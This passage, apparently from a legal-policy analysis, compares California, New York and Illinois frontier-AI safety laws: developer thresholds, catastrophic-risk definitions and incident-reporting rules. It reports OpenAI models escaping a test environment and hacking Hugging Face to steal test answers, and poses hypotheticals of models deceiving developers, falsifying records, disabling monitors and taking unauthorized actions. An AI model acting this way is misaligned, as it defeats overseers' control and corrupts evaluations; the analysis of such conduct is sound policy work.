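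New York first used a test based on spending instead of revenue. An early State Senate text of its bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model with computing costs above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Law firms disagree on whether the $5 million condition survived. Cooley includes it in the original law, while Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the bill the legislature passed as having only the $100 million test for developers.

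Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amended version, which uses California's revenue test. Most of the amendments made New York's law more like California's. This makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it doesn't show that revenue is a better test than spending.

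The amended RAISE Act drops companies that spend heavily and sell little, but it also adds some that the old law missed. A company with $600 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations for only $90 million would have been outside the old law, because it had not spent $100 million, but the new law applies to it in full. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes only the first effect when it says the change narrows the group of large developers.

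### A laboratory with almost no revenue

Suppose a laboratory has raised $2 billion from investors, none of whom controls it, and earns $10 million a year in revenue. It uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model. At the speed given earlier for an H100 chip, this takes about 104 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $208 million.

The laboratory is a frontier developer, but its revenue is only 2% of the threshold for the full duties. If it keeps the model in-house to speed up its own research, it would not have to report anything to any state unless a critical safety incident occurred.

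New York's original spending test would have covered this laboratory, which spent twice the $100 million threshold on a single model. Under the revenue test, its duties would stay the same even if it trained a model ten times larger next year.

### A company that passes the line in March

Suppose a frontier developer earns $400 million in 2026 and more than $500 million between January 1 and mid-March 2027. Because the threshold applies to the preceding calendar year's revenue, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028, nine and a half months later. Under the earlier $100 million threshold, it would have owed the full duties throughout 2027.

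If frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has found, it will grow about 3.6-fold in nine and a half months.

The delay makes the test predictable. Revenue for a completed year is fixed, so a company can usually tell on January 1 which duties it will have all year. A fast-growing company also gets months of warning, which it needs because none of the acts gives it extra time to publish a framework. Illinois gives developers 90 days after they first qualify, but only for the audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This company would have until March 31, 2028 to hire an auditor.

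The fixed date also gives the company a reason to release a new model sooner. If it releases the model on December 20, 2027, it needs to publish only the basic report, but if it waits until January 5, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

A takeover can end the delay early. If a firm with $10 billion in 2026 revenue buys the company in April 2027, their combined revenue for the preceding year is far more than $500 million. The natural reading is that the full duties begin as soon as the two become affiliates. The delay also applies when revenue falls, so a large developer whose sales collapse keeps its full duties until the following January.

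### A supermarket chain that fine-tunes a model

A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales, like the travel company in the earlier example, adds 10^21 operations of fine-tuning to an open-weight model already above the compute threshold. At the same assumed $2 an hour, the fine-tuning costs the chain about $1,400.

The chain is a frontier developer only if the original developer's compute counts, which is unsettled. If it counts, the chain's grocery sales make it a large frontier developer. It must then publish a framework covering risks such as biological weapons and loss of control and, in Illinois, pay for a yearly audit from 2028. The chain, which spent $1,400 on training, would then have heavier duties than a laboratory that spent $208 million. If the original developer's compute does not count, the chain has no duties.

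The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, proposed two rules for modified models. A company would not have counted as a frontier developer just because an unaffiliated person modified its model. The person who modified it would have counted if they met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The enacted law contains neither rule. The draft would not have settled the supermarket's case, because it did not say whether the original training compute counted toward the modified version. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them.

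### Which companies are above the line

SB 53 does not require California to publish a list of large frontier developers. New York and Illinois must each list the companies that have filed disclosure statements, and both filing requirements take effect on January 1, 2027. Those lists will be the first official record of which companies consider themselves covered, but they will omit any company that wrongly believes it is exempt.

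Without a list of covered developers, an outsider must combine estimates of training compute with revenue figures. Epoch AI's estimates put xAI clearly above 10^26 operations, but the evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain. A company listed on a stock exchange publishes its revenue, but a privately held laboratory usually does not have to, so it may be hard to check whether the laboratory owes the full duties.

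Safety policies published before the law are a poor guide to which developers it covers. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that it already published such a policy and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. These voluntary policies suggest which companies could easily produce a framework, but they do not show that a company has crossed both thresholds.

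The laws may also cover foreign companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. This is less certain for California, because SB 53 does not define its geographic reach and California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

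### Whether revenue is the right measure

SB 53's revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford the full duties. The law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the definition of a large frontier developer "applies to well-resourced frontier developers". The test can be criticized for measuring sales rather than danger, since having few paying customers does not make a model safer, but measuring danger is not its stated purpose.

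Revenue is a practical threshold because companies already calculate it, auditors often check it, and it is far less open to dispute than training compute. A company can also tell whether it meets the threshold without testing its models.

Revenue is a poor measure of resources for the companies whose duties depend on it. Few small businesses can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold already exempts most of them. Among developers that train their own models from scratch, the revenue threshold mainly exempts from the full duties those that can pay for a huge training run but have few sales. A developer that can spend $208 million on training can also afford to write a safety framework.

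The revenue test is more useful if courts decide that an earlier developer's compute counts, because it would then exempt the ten-person startup in the earlier fine-tuning example from the framework and audit requirements. It may also matter more as chips get cheaper and smaller companies can afford to reach 10^26 operations.

Anthropic's argument that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models is reasonable for companies in general, but much weaker for those that have already passed 10^26 operations, the only companies whose duties depend on the revenue test. The trade groups' example, DeepSeek-V3, is a weak counterexample because it is so far below the compute threshold that the laws would not cover it even without the revenue test. The laboratory with $2 billion in funding and almost no sales is a better one.

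California's officials knew that smaller developers' models might become dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. The Legislature conceded in finding (n) of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day warrant further legislation. The Illinois act has no such finding, although another bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeated California's wording.

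Finding (n) does not explain how the Legislature would know when new legislation was needed. An earlier version of SB 53 required the attorney general to ask for it if other developers needed to be covered, according to a sponsors' letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee. The enacted version instead relies on yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which will have little information about these developers. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send risk summaries, and companies that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations do not have to report anything. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. Employees of smaller frontier developers can give earlier warnings if they are willing to come forward. California is therefore mostly waiting for evidence of danger from these companies, although it adopted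 standing duties for larger developers to avoid such a wait.

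## Judging whether a risk counts as catastrophic

A large frontier developer's framework and risk summaries cover catastrophic risk, so the company has to work out which risks qualify. California and New York define the term in nearly identical words, and the Illinois definitions follow theirs closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A risk qualifies only if it is foreseeable and material, the model would contribute materially to the harm, and the harm would be large enough and come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things the definition lists.

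### Likelihood and contribution

Developers have to judge likelihood without a numerical threshold. Neither the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive nor the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. Two careful companies could disagree about whether a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $2 billion loss is material.

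Because likelihood and severity are separate tests, the definition can include a risk with a small expected loss and exclude one with a much larger expected loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $2 billion has an expected loss of $2 million a year. An even chance each year of losing $900 million has an expected loss of $450 million a year, but it is not a catastrophic risk, however likely it is, because the loss would be below $1 billion.

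A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only or main cause. The acts leave open whether its contribution is material if the people responsible could have caused the harm without it. A model clearly contributes if it supplies the one step a group of weapon-makers could not work out for itself, but the case is harder if it saves a competent group a week of reading.

The harm can also come from a model the developer never released, because the definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. A developer must therefore consider what someone could do with a model stolen from its servers.

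### The amount of harm

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries passes the test of more than 50 people. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", which should include stolen cryptocurrency. But California and New York both exclude any fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares. If a cyberattack does $300 million of damage to a company's systems and its share price then drops by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts. Without this rule, a fall of just over 0.1% in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion would exceed the $1 billion threshold.

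An earlier version of SB 53 set several of these thresholds differently. The table compares the July 8, 2025 version, as summarized by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with the law California enacted that September.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
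| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting equity |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
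| Exclusions | None listed | Publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 made the definition broader, but most of the other changes made it narrower. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists the new exclusions and the "narrowing and refining" of definitions among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It does not single out the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct", though that removal may have mattered more than the lower threshold.

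### What the single-incident rule leaves out

If AI agents attacked forty companies over a year and each attack cost $100 million, the total would be four times the $1 billion threshold, but none would qualify because each would cost only a tenth of it. Similarly, forty attacks that each seriously injured 50 people would injure 2,000 in all, but none would qualify because none would injure more than 50.

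Losses of this size occur. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a theft of more than $100 million in bitcoin from users of Coldcard, a device for storing cryptocurrency. Its maker, Coinkite, had reviewed the device's software with AI tools, which missed the flaw the thieves exploited. The theft would probably fail the conduct test too, because the AI overlooked a flaw rather than carrying out an attack.

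Neither California nor New York defines a "single incident". A program that strikes forty companies in one night looks like one incident, but if a model attacks one company a week for forty weeks, those attacks look like separate incidents. The July wording might have covered both cases, since forty linked attacks could form one course of conduct. A court could take the removal of those words as evidence that the Legislature did not want separate attacks added together. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which favors a broader reading, but the deletion is more specific evidence of the Legislature's intent.

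A careful developer might still have to assess the forty attacks, because the definition covers future risk as well as past losses. A model that can carry out forty separate $100 million attacks might foreseeably carry out eleven at once, causing $1.1 billion in losses. The series would then be evidence of a catastrophic risk, even though no single attack was catastrophic.

This argument works less well for harm that is hard to concentrate in a single incident. If AI agents defraud a million people of $5,000 each, the total is $5 billion, but the frauds may have nothing in common except the model behind them. The developer could reasonably conclude that no single incident would come close to $1 billion.

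### The three kinds of conduct and the exclusions

The definition covers weapons more broadly than cyberattacks. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if a person directs the model at every step. A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang plans and supervises an attack that shuts down a power grid with code written by a model, the risk probably falls outside the definition, however much damage the attack does. The July version would have included it, because assisting in a cyberattack was enough.

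The remaining kind of conduct is evading the control of the developer or user. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. This fits the definition closely, since the models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack on their own. Stealing test answers falls far short of $1 billion in damage, but the incident makes it much harder to argue that a more destructive attack of the same kind is unforeseeable.

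The exclusions remove some risks that would otherwise qualify:

- Information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form does not count, unless its only other source is a foundation model. If a textbook already contains the same instructions, the developer can leave them out of its assessment. It cannot do so merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.
- Lawful activity by the federal government does not count. A developer need not treat a lawful US military operation as a catastrophic risk, even if the operation uses its model and kills more than 50 people. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments.
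- Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly repeats the main definition.

The rule on public information is open to interpretation when the facts are public but scattered. A model that gathers steps from a hundred papers, puts them in order and corrects a user's mistakes provides help that no single paper does. A developer that excluded such help because each fact was already public would need a generous reading of "substantially similar form".

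### Whether the law should cover harm that accumulates

Adding up the damage from forty attacks, each assessed on its own, may even understate the harm they do together. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, in which a single event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact until a society can't absorb another shock. Kasirzadeh is writing about threats to humanity's survival, which are far larger than 50 deaths or $1 billion, but the reasoning also applies at a smaller scale. The fortieth attack may do more harm than the first if earlier attacks have exhausted the insurers and security teams that companies rely on.

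A definition based on sudden, severe harm can also affect what companies monitor. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tracked how well models could persuade people. Its highest threshold for persuasion was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argued that OpenAI still had its own responsibility.

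The case for a narrow definition is that a law on catastrophes should not try to cover every harm from AI. Fraud, theft and negligence are already unlawful or grounds for a lawsuit, and SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights. The law firm Akerman called the Illinois bill "intentionally modest" and said few people would argue that the risks it covers should go unregulated. A short list also makes it clear what developers should test for. Similarly, under Anthropic's federal proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would test their models against four "Enumerated Risk" categories and publish a summary of the results.

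This is a good reason not to require a full safety framework for every kind of fraud, but a weaker reason to leave accumulating harm out of the reports. Victims of each attack can get compensation under other laws, but a court hearing one victim's case may not learn that there were thirty-nine others, or that the same model was used in every attack. The developer may be the only party able to see the pattern. Asking it for a yearly count of known attacks and their estimated cost would be much less demanding than asking it to manage each harm as a potential catastrophe.

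### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the exchange's account. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. They interviewed him several times for a job at a company that did not exist and sent him a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used his computer and one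 of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying the wallets.

The theft easily meets the harm threshold. Even if Binance recovers all of the roughly $2.85 billion that others had frozen or intercepted by November 3, the loss would still be about $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, but this only changes who bears them. The theft also looks like a single incident because the attackers emptied the wallets in one operation, even though they prepared for five months and stole several currencies.

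The AI tool's role is much less clear. If the tool ran on a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, the theft did not involve a frontier model and the analysis ends there. If it ran on a frontier model, the next question is whether the model contributed materially. The tool helped the attackers reach two more computers, which seems important. But in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, attributed the other steps to classic methods, such as the fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and said that "none of it required a model". A court might still find the contribution material if the attackers relied on the tool, even if another method would have worked.

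The conduct test is the hardest one for this theft to meet. According to Binance, human hackers planned the operation and used the tool for their own ends, which looks like meaningful human supervision, even though the supervisors were criminals. The tool did not obviously evade the control of its user, Binance, because the intruders took control of it and it followed their instructions, though one could argue otherwise. The theft would qualify more easily if the tool had chosen its own targets and broken into the two computers without direction, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it did.

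On present evidence, the theft probably falls outside the definition, although it cost more than six times the threshold. Under the July version, it would have been enough that the tool assisted in a cyberattack, and the remaining dispute would have been about whether its contribution was material. Segal called the theft the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. In future assessments, developers that sell models for such tools can no longer easily call such misuse unforeseeable.

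### Thresholds that developers write themselves

The definition sets how much harm is catastrophic, but not what a model must be able to do to make that harm a real possibility. Each large frontier developer sets its own capability thresholds for this in its framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, describes these thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for strong new safeguards. Developers use test results to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR found that 12 companies had published safety policies.

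A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds. New York asks for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" this. Neither state sets the thresholds itself. Anthropic had argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements" of this kind so that companies could adapt them as best practices emerged. The developer can change its thresholds at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It must comply with its published framework or face a fine.

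Developers also decide when a model is "substantially modified", which determines whether a new version needs its own transparency report. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual change. For example, a developer might update a model every month, with each update adding 2 points to its score on a biology test, and treat a gain of more than 5 points as substantial. If its framework compares each version with the previous one, none of the twelve updates needs a report, although the score rises by 24 points over the year. If the framework compares each version with the last one the developer reported on, the third update needs a report, because the gain has reached 6 points.

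The framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but the law does not define that word. A developer could measure extensive use by the number of employees using the model, the computing power it consumes or the amount of work it does without supervision. If a few engineers had a model run most of a company's research unsupervised, its use would be extensive by the amount of work but not by the number of employees.

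### How OpenAI and Anthropic have handled biological weapons

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used similar thresholds for biological weapons, the "High" and ASL-3 levels described earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made biological and chemical capabilities one of its three main categories. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's test was whether a model could "substantially increase" someone's ability.

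The law's threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both depend on terms that are hard to quantify. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's threshold does not make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon with the model's help, the first reading would require one success and the second would require 10,000. One such weapon could kill far more than 50 people, so a model might pose a catastrophic risk under the law while its developer judged it to be below the High threshold.

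OpenAI also changed how a risk rating affects a model's release. Until April 2025, it said it would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the new framework dropped the low and medium levels and kept only High and Critical. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

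Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. According to Obsolete, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that in internal tests the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. By February 2026, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High on biology.

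OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models rose quickly. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, below High in its safety report, but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, while acknowledging in that model's safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, then announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its latest results. Acting on such doubts is safer than waiting for proof, but it makes the real threshold harder for outsiders to identify, because the threshold then depends on how much doubt a company will tolerate as well as on the wording of its framework.

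### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early dispute over what it means to comply with a framework under SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research once the model reached High on cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

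OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said its safety report for the model had clarified the intent. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on tests and the judgment of OpenAI's internal experts. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

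Whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on how it worded its own framework, and the public evidence does not settle the question. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. If the court found that it required the safeguards regardless of autonomy, a clarification in a safety report would be a weak defense. OpenAI could have narrowed its commitment by amending the framework and publishing its reasons.

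A developer therefore has a legal incentive to write vague thresholds, because precise ones make violations easier to prove. A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, raised the related concern that the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would encourage companies to say less about it. The author replied that companies must still publish their frameworks and risk assessments. This requirement prevents companies from saying nothing, but it does not make their thresholds precise.

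The Hugging Face break-in raised the same problem for OpenAI's Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the company had to halt further development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Nolan explains that a model reaches the threshold if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models appeared to meet the standard. But Johnston acknowledged that the framework also refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the threshold crossed, and promised a technical report after its review.

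OpenAI's framework began as a voluntary commitment, which is how Nolan's July article describes it, but since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI would find it difficult to repeat its February argument about autonomy for the models, which had reportedly worked independently for days. Illinois's audits may help with such disputes from 2028, but Akerman describes their purpose as checking that a developer complies with its own policies. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its threshold without deciding whether the threshold was in the right place.

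### What the quarterly summaries leave out

A large frontier developer must regularly send each state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally. This wording limits the summaries to risks that meet the definition and that the developer has assessed, so a developer that makes no assessment in a quarter may have nothing to summarize.

A gradual trend can therefore be left out of the summaries. For example, a developer's in-house agents might take 10 unauthorized actions in the first quarter, then 20, 40 and 80, at an average cost of $1 million each, for a total of 150 actions and $150 million in a year. If the number keeps doubling each quarter, there will be 2,400 actions in the second year, costing $2.4 billion, but each will still cost only about $1 million. The developer must report the trend only if it is part of an assessment of catastrophic risk,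 perhaps because the developer sees it as a sign that a much larger failure is foreseeable. A conscientious company would probably include it in such an assessment, since its framework must cover the risk of models getting around oversight, but a company that treated each action as a minor fault could leave them all out.

The forty attacks on outside companies are even less likely to appear. The quarterly summaries cover only the developer's internal use of its models, so they would exclude attacks by customers' agents, whatever the total cost. The developer assesses the risks of public use in its transparency report, but that report is due when it releases a model, before most of the harm could occur.

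Employees may be able to report some of what the summaries omit. California's employee protections define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a smaller model that the company's framework did not cover. The danger would still have to meet the tests for severity, conduct and a single incident.

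The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their websites. The enacted law requires only confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and exempts those summaries from public records requests. New York's summaries are also confidential, but its law expressly allows the office that receives them to share them with other government bodies. California's law gives similar permission for incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention the summaries. California's yearly review of the law's definitions does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it need not consider whether the summaries should cover more.

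## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, even if its revenue is too low for the framework and risk-summary duties. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, note that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. Going by the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive, a developer has to answer five questions:

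1. Does the event concern one of the developer's own frontier models?
2. Did someone access, change or copy out the model's weights without authorization, and did death or bodily injury result?
3. Did harm result from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk?
4. Did the developer lose control of the model, and did this cause death or bodily injury?
5. Did the model use deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring? If so, did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk?

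The developer must report the event if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the others.

Theft of a model's weights is not reportable by itself, even though the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards and the developer cannot get it back. Suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights in February and use the model in September to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer has no duty to report the theft to any state in February. It must report in September, but only if it discovers both the death and the connection to its stolen model.

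The same condition applies to loss of control, a term none of the acts defines. If a model escapes its developer's control while running a warehouse robot and the robot breaks a worker's wrist, the developer must report it, because one injury is enough and it need not be serious. If an escaped model does $900 million of damage but injures nobody, the event is not reportable as a loss of control, and probably not as a catastrophic risk either.

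Deception is the only category that does not require harm, but it has three other conditions. First, the model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. Second, there is an exception for evaluations, so a developer that tests whether its model will disable a monitor, and finds that it does, does not have to report the result under this category. The exception makes sense because a duty to report every such result would discourage companies from running the tests. The third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or pointed to greater danger, until someone investigates it. They argue that incident reports should help produce that information, so the duty to report should not depend on already having it.

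### Whether the harm must reach the full threshold

The catastrophic-risk category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is unclear whether that harm must itself affect more than 50 people or exceed $1 billion. If it must, the category might not cover an attack in which a man uses a frontier model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a subway station, killing 10 people and seriously injuring 20.

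On the narrow reading, the attack is not a reportable incident, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of harm above one of those thresholds and so materializes only when the harm is that large. Arnold and Llerena read the category this way. On the wider reading, the attack is reportable because the category requires only "harm", of any amount. The developer's own assessment may have warned of this kind of attack, even though this one killed fewer people than it could have.

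The narrow reading is more natural, since a risk of one harm has not quite materialized when a smaller harm occurs. Lawmakers also wrote "death or bodily injury" into two of the other categories, so they could have set a lower threshold here too. But the rule that courts should interpret SB 53 liberally favors the wider reading. A cautious developer would report the subway attack, because it can file an amended report later and the acts set no penalty for reporting too much.

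The choice matters most when harm grows slowly. Suppose a model helps someone make a pathogen, and the number of people who have died or become seriously ill reaches 12 on day 5, 40 on day 20 and 51 on day 24. On the narrow reading, the duty to report begins on day 24 at the earliest. The report could arrive as late as day 27 in New York and Illinois and day 39 in California. Hospitals would have told the state about the outbreak by then, but perhaps not about the model's role in it.

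### How harm became a condition

In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that SB 53's author had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee listed this change and the higher revenue threshold among the concessions to the bill's opponents, but did not say which categories had changed. In the enacted text, the categories that depend on death or bodily injury are theft of model weights and loss of control. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill as a whole to lobbying by the technology industry.

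New York made a similar change in 2026, when it replaced its list of reportable incidents with the one in California's enacted law. The original 2025 act used the term "safety incident", which included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident didn't have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a very similar list. Under either text, the theft in the hospital example would probably have been reportable in February, when it happened.

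The change fits badly with the California Legislature's aim of using incident reports to respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. Reports due only after someone has died or been injured come too late for that, so only the deception category can provide early warning.

### When the clock starts

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
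| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

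When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises an alarm on Monday, March 1, 2027. By noon on Wednesday, engineers have strong evidence from logs that a model falsified its records to hide what it was doing, in a way that meets all the conditions of the deception category. An internal review confirms this on March 20.

The developer must report to Illinois by noon on Saturday, March 6. New York's deadline is probably the same, but the New York State Senate's version of the text joins the two starting points with "or", so a developer might argue that the deadline runs only from the determination on March 20. California's deadline depends on when the developer "discovered" the incident. The report is due on March 18 if the developer discovered it on March 3, or on April 4 if discovery requires the review's conclusion.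 A company has much less to gain from a slow review under a standard based on reasonable belief.

None of the acts sets a deadline for detecting an event, and none of the reporting deadlines starts if the developer fails to notice it. A 72-hour deadline therefore does not make a company with poor monitoring report any sooner. Large frontier developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but smaller developers do not need a framework.

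The 24-hour rule is also limited to critical safety incidents that have already occurred. If thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will use the model to attack a hospital the next day, the danger is imminent, but the theft is not yet a critical safety incident because it has not injured anyone. The 24-hour rule therefore does not clearly apply, though other laws may require the developer to warn the police, and any sensible company would do so anyway.

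California can also accept a federal reporting system in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer that follows the designated standard complies with SB 53's incident-reporting section, even if it sends its reports only to the federal government. New York has a similar rule but requires the developer to send the state a copy at the same time.

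This option may soon matter. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. If that process covers more kinds of event than the state laws do, federal officials could learn of incidents that California officials never hear about.

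### The Hugging Face case

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California's was the only one of the three laws in force.

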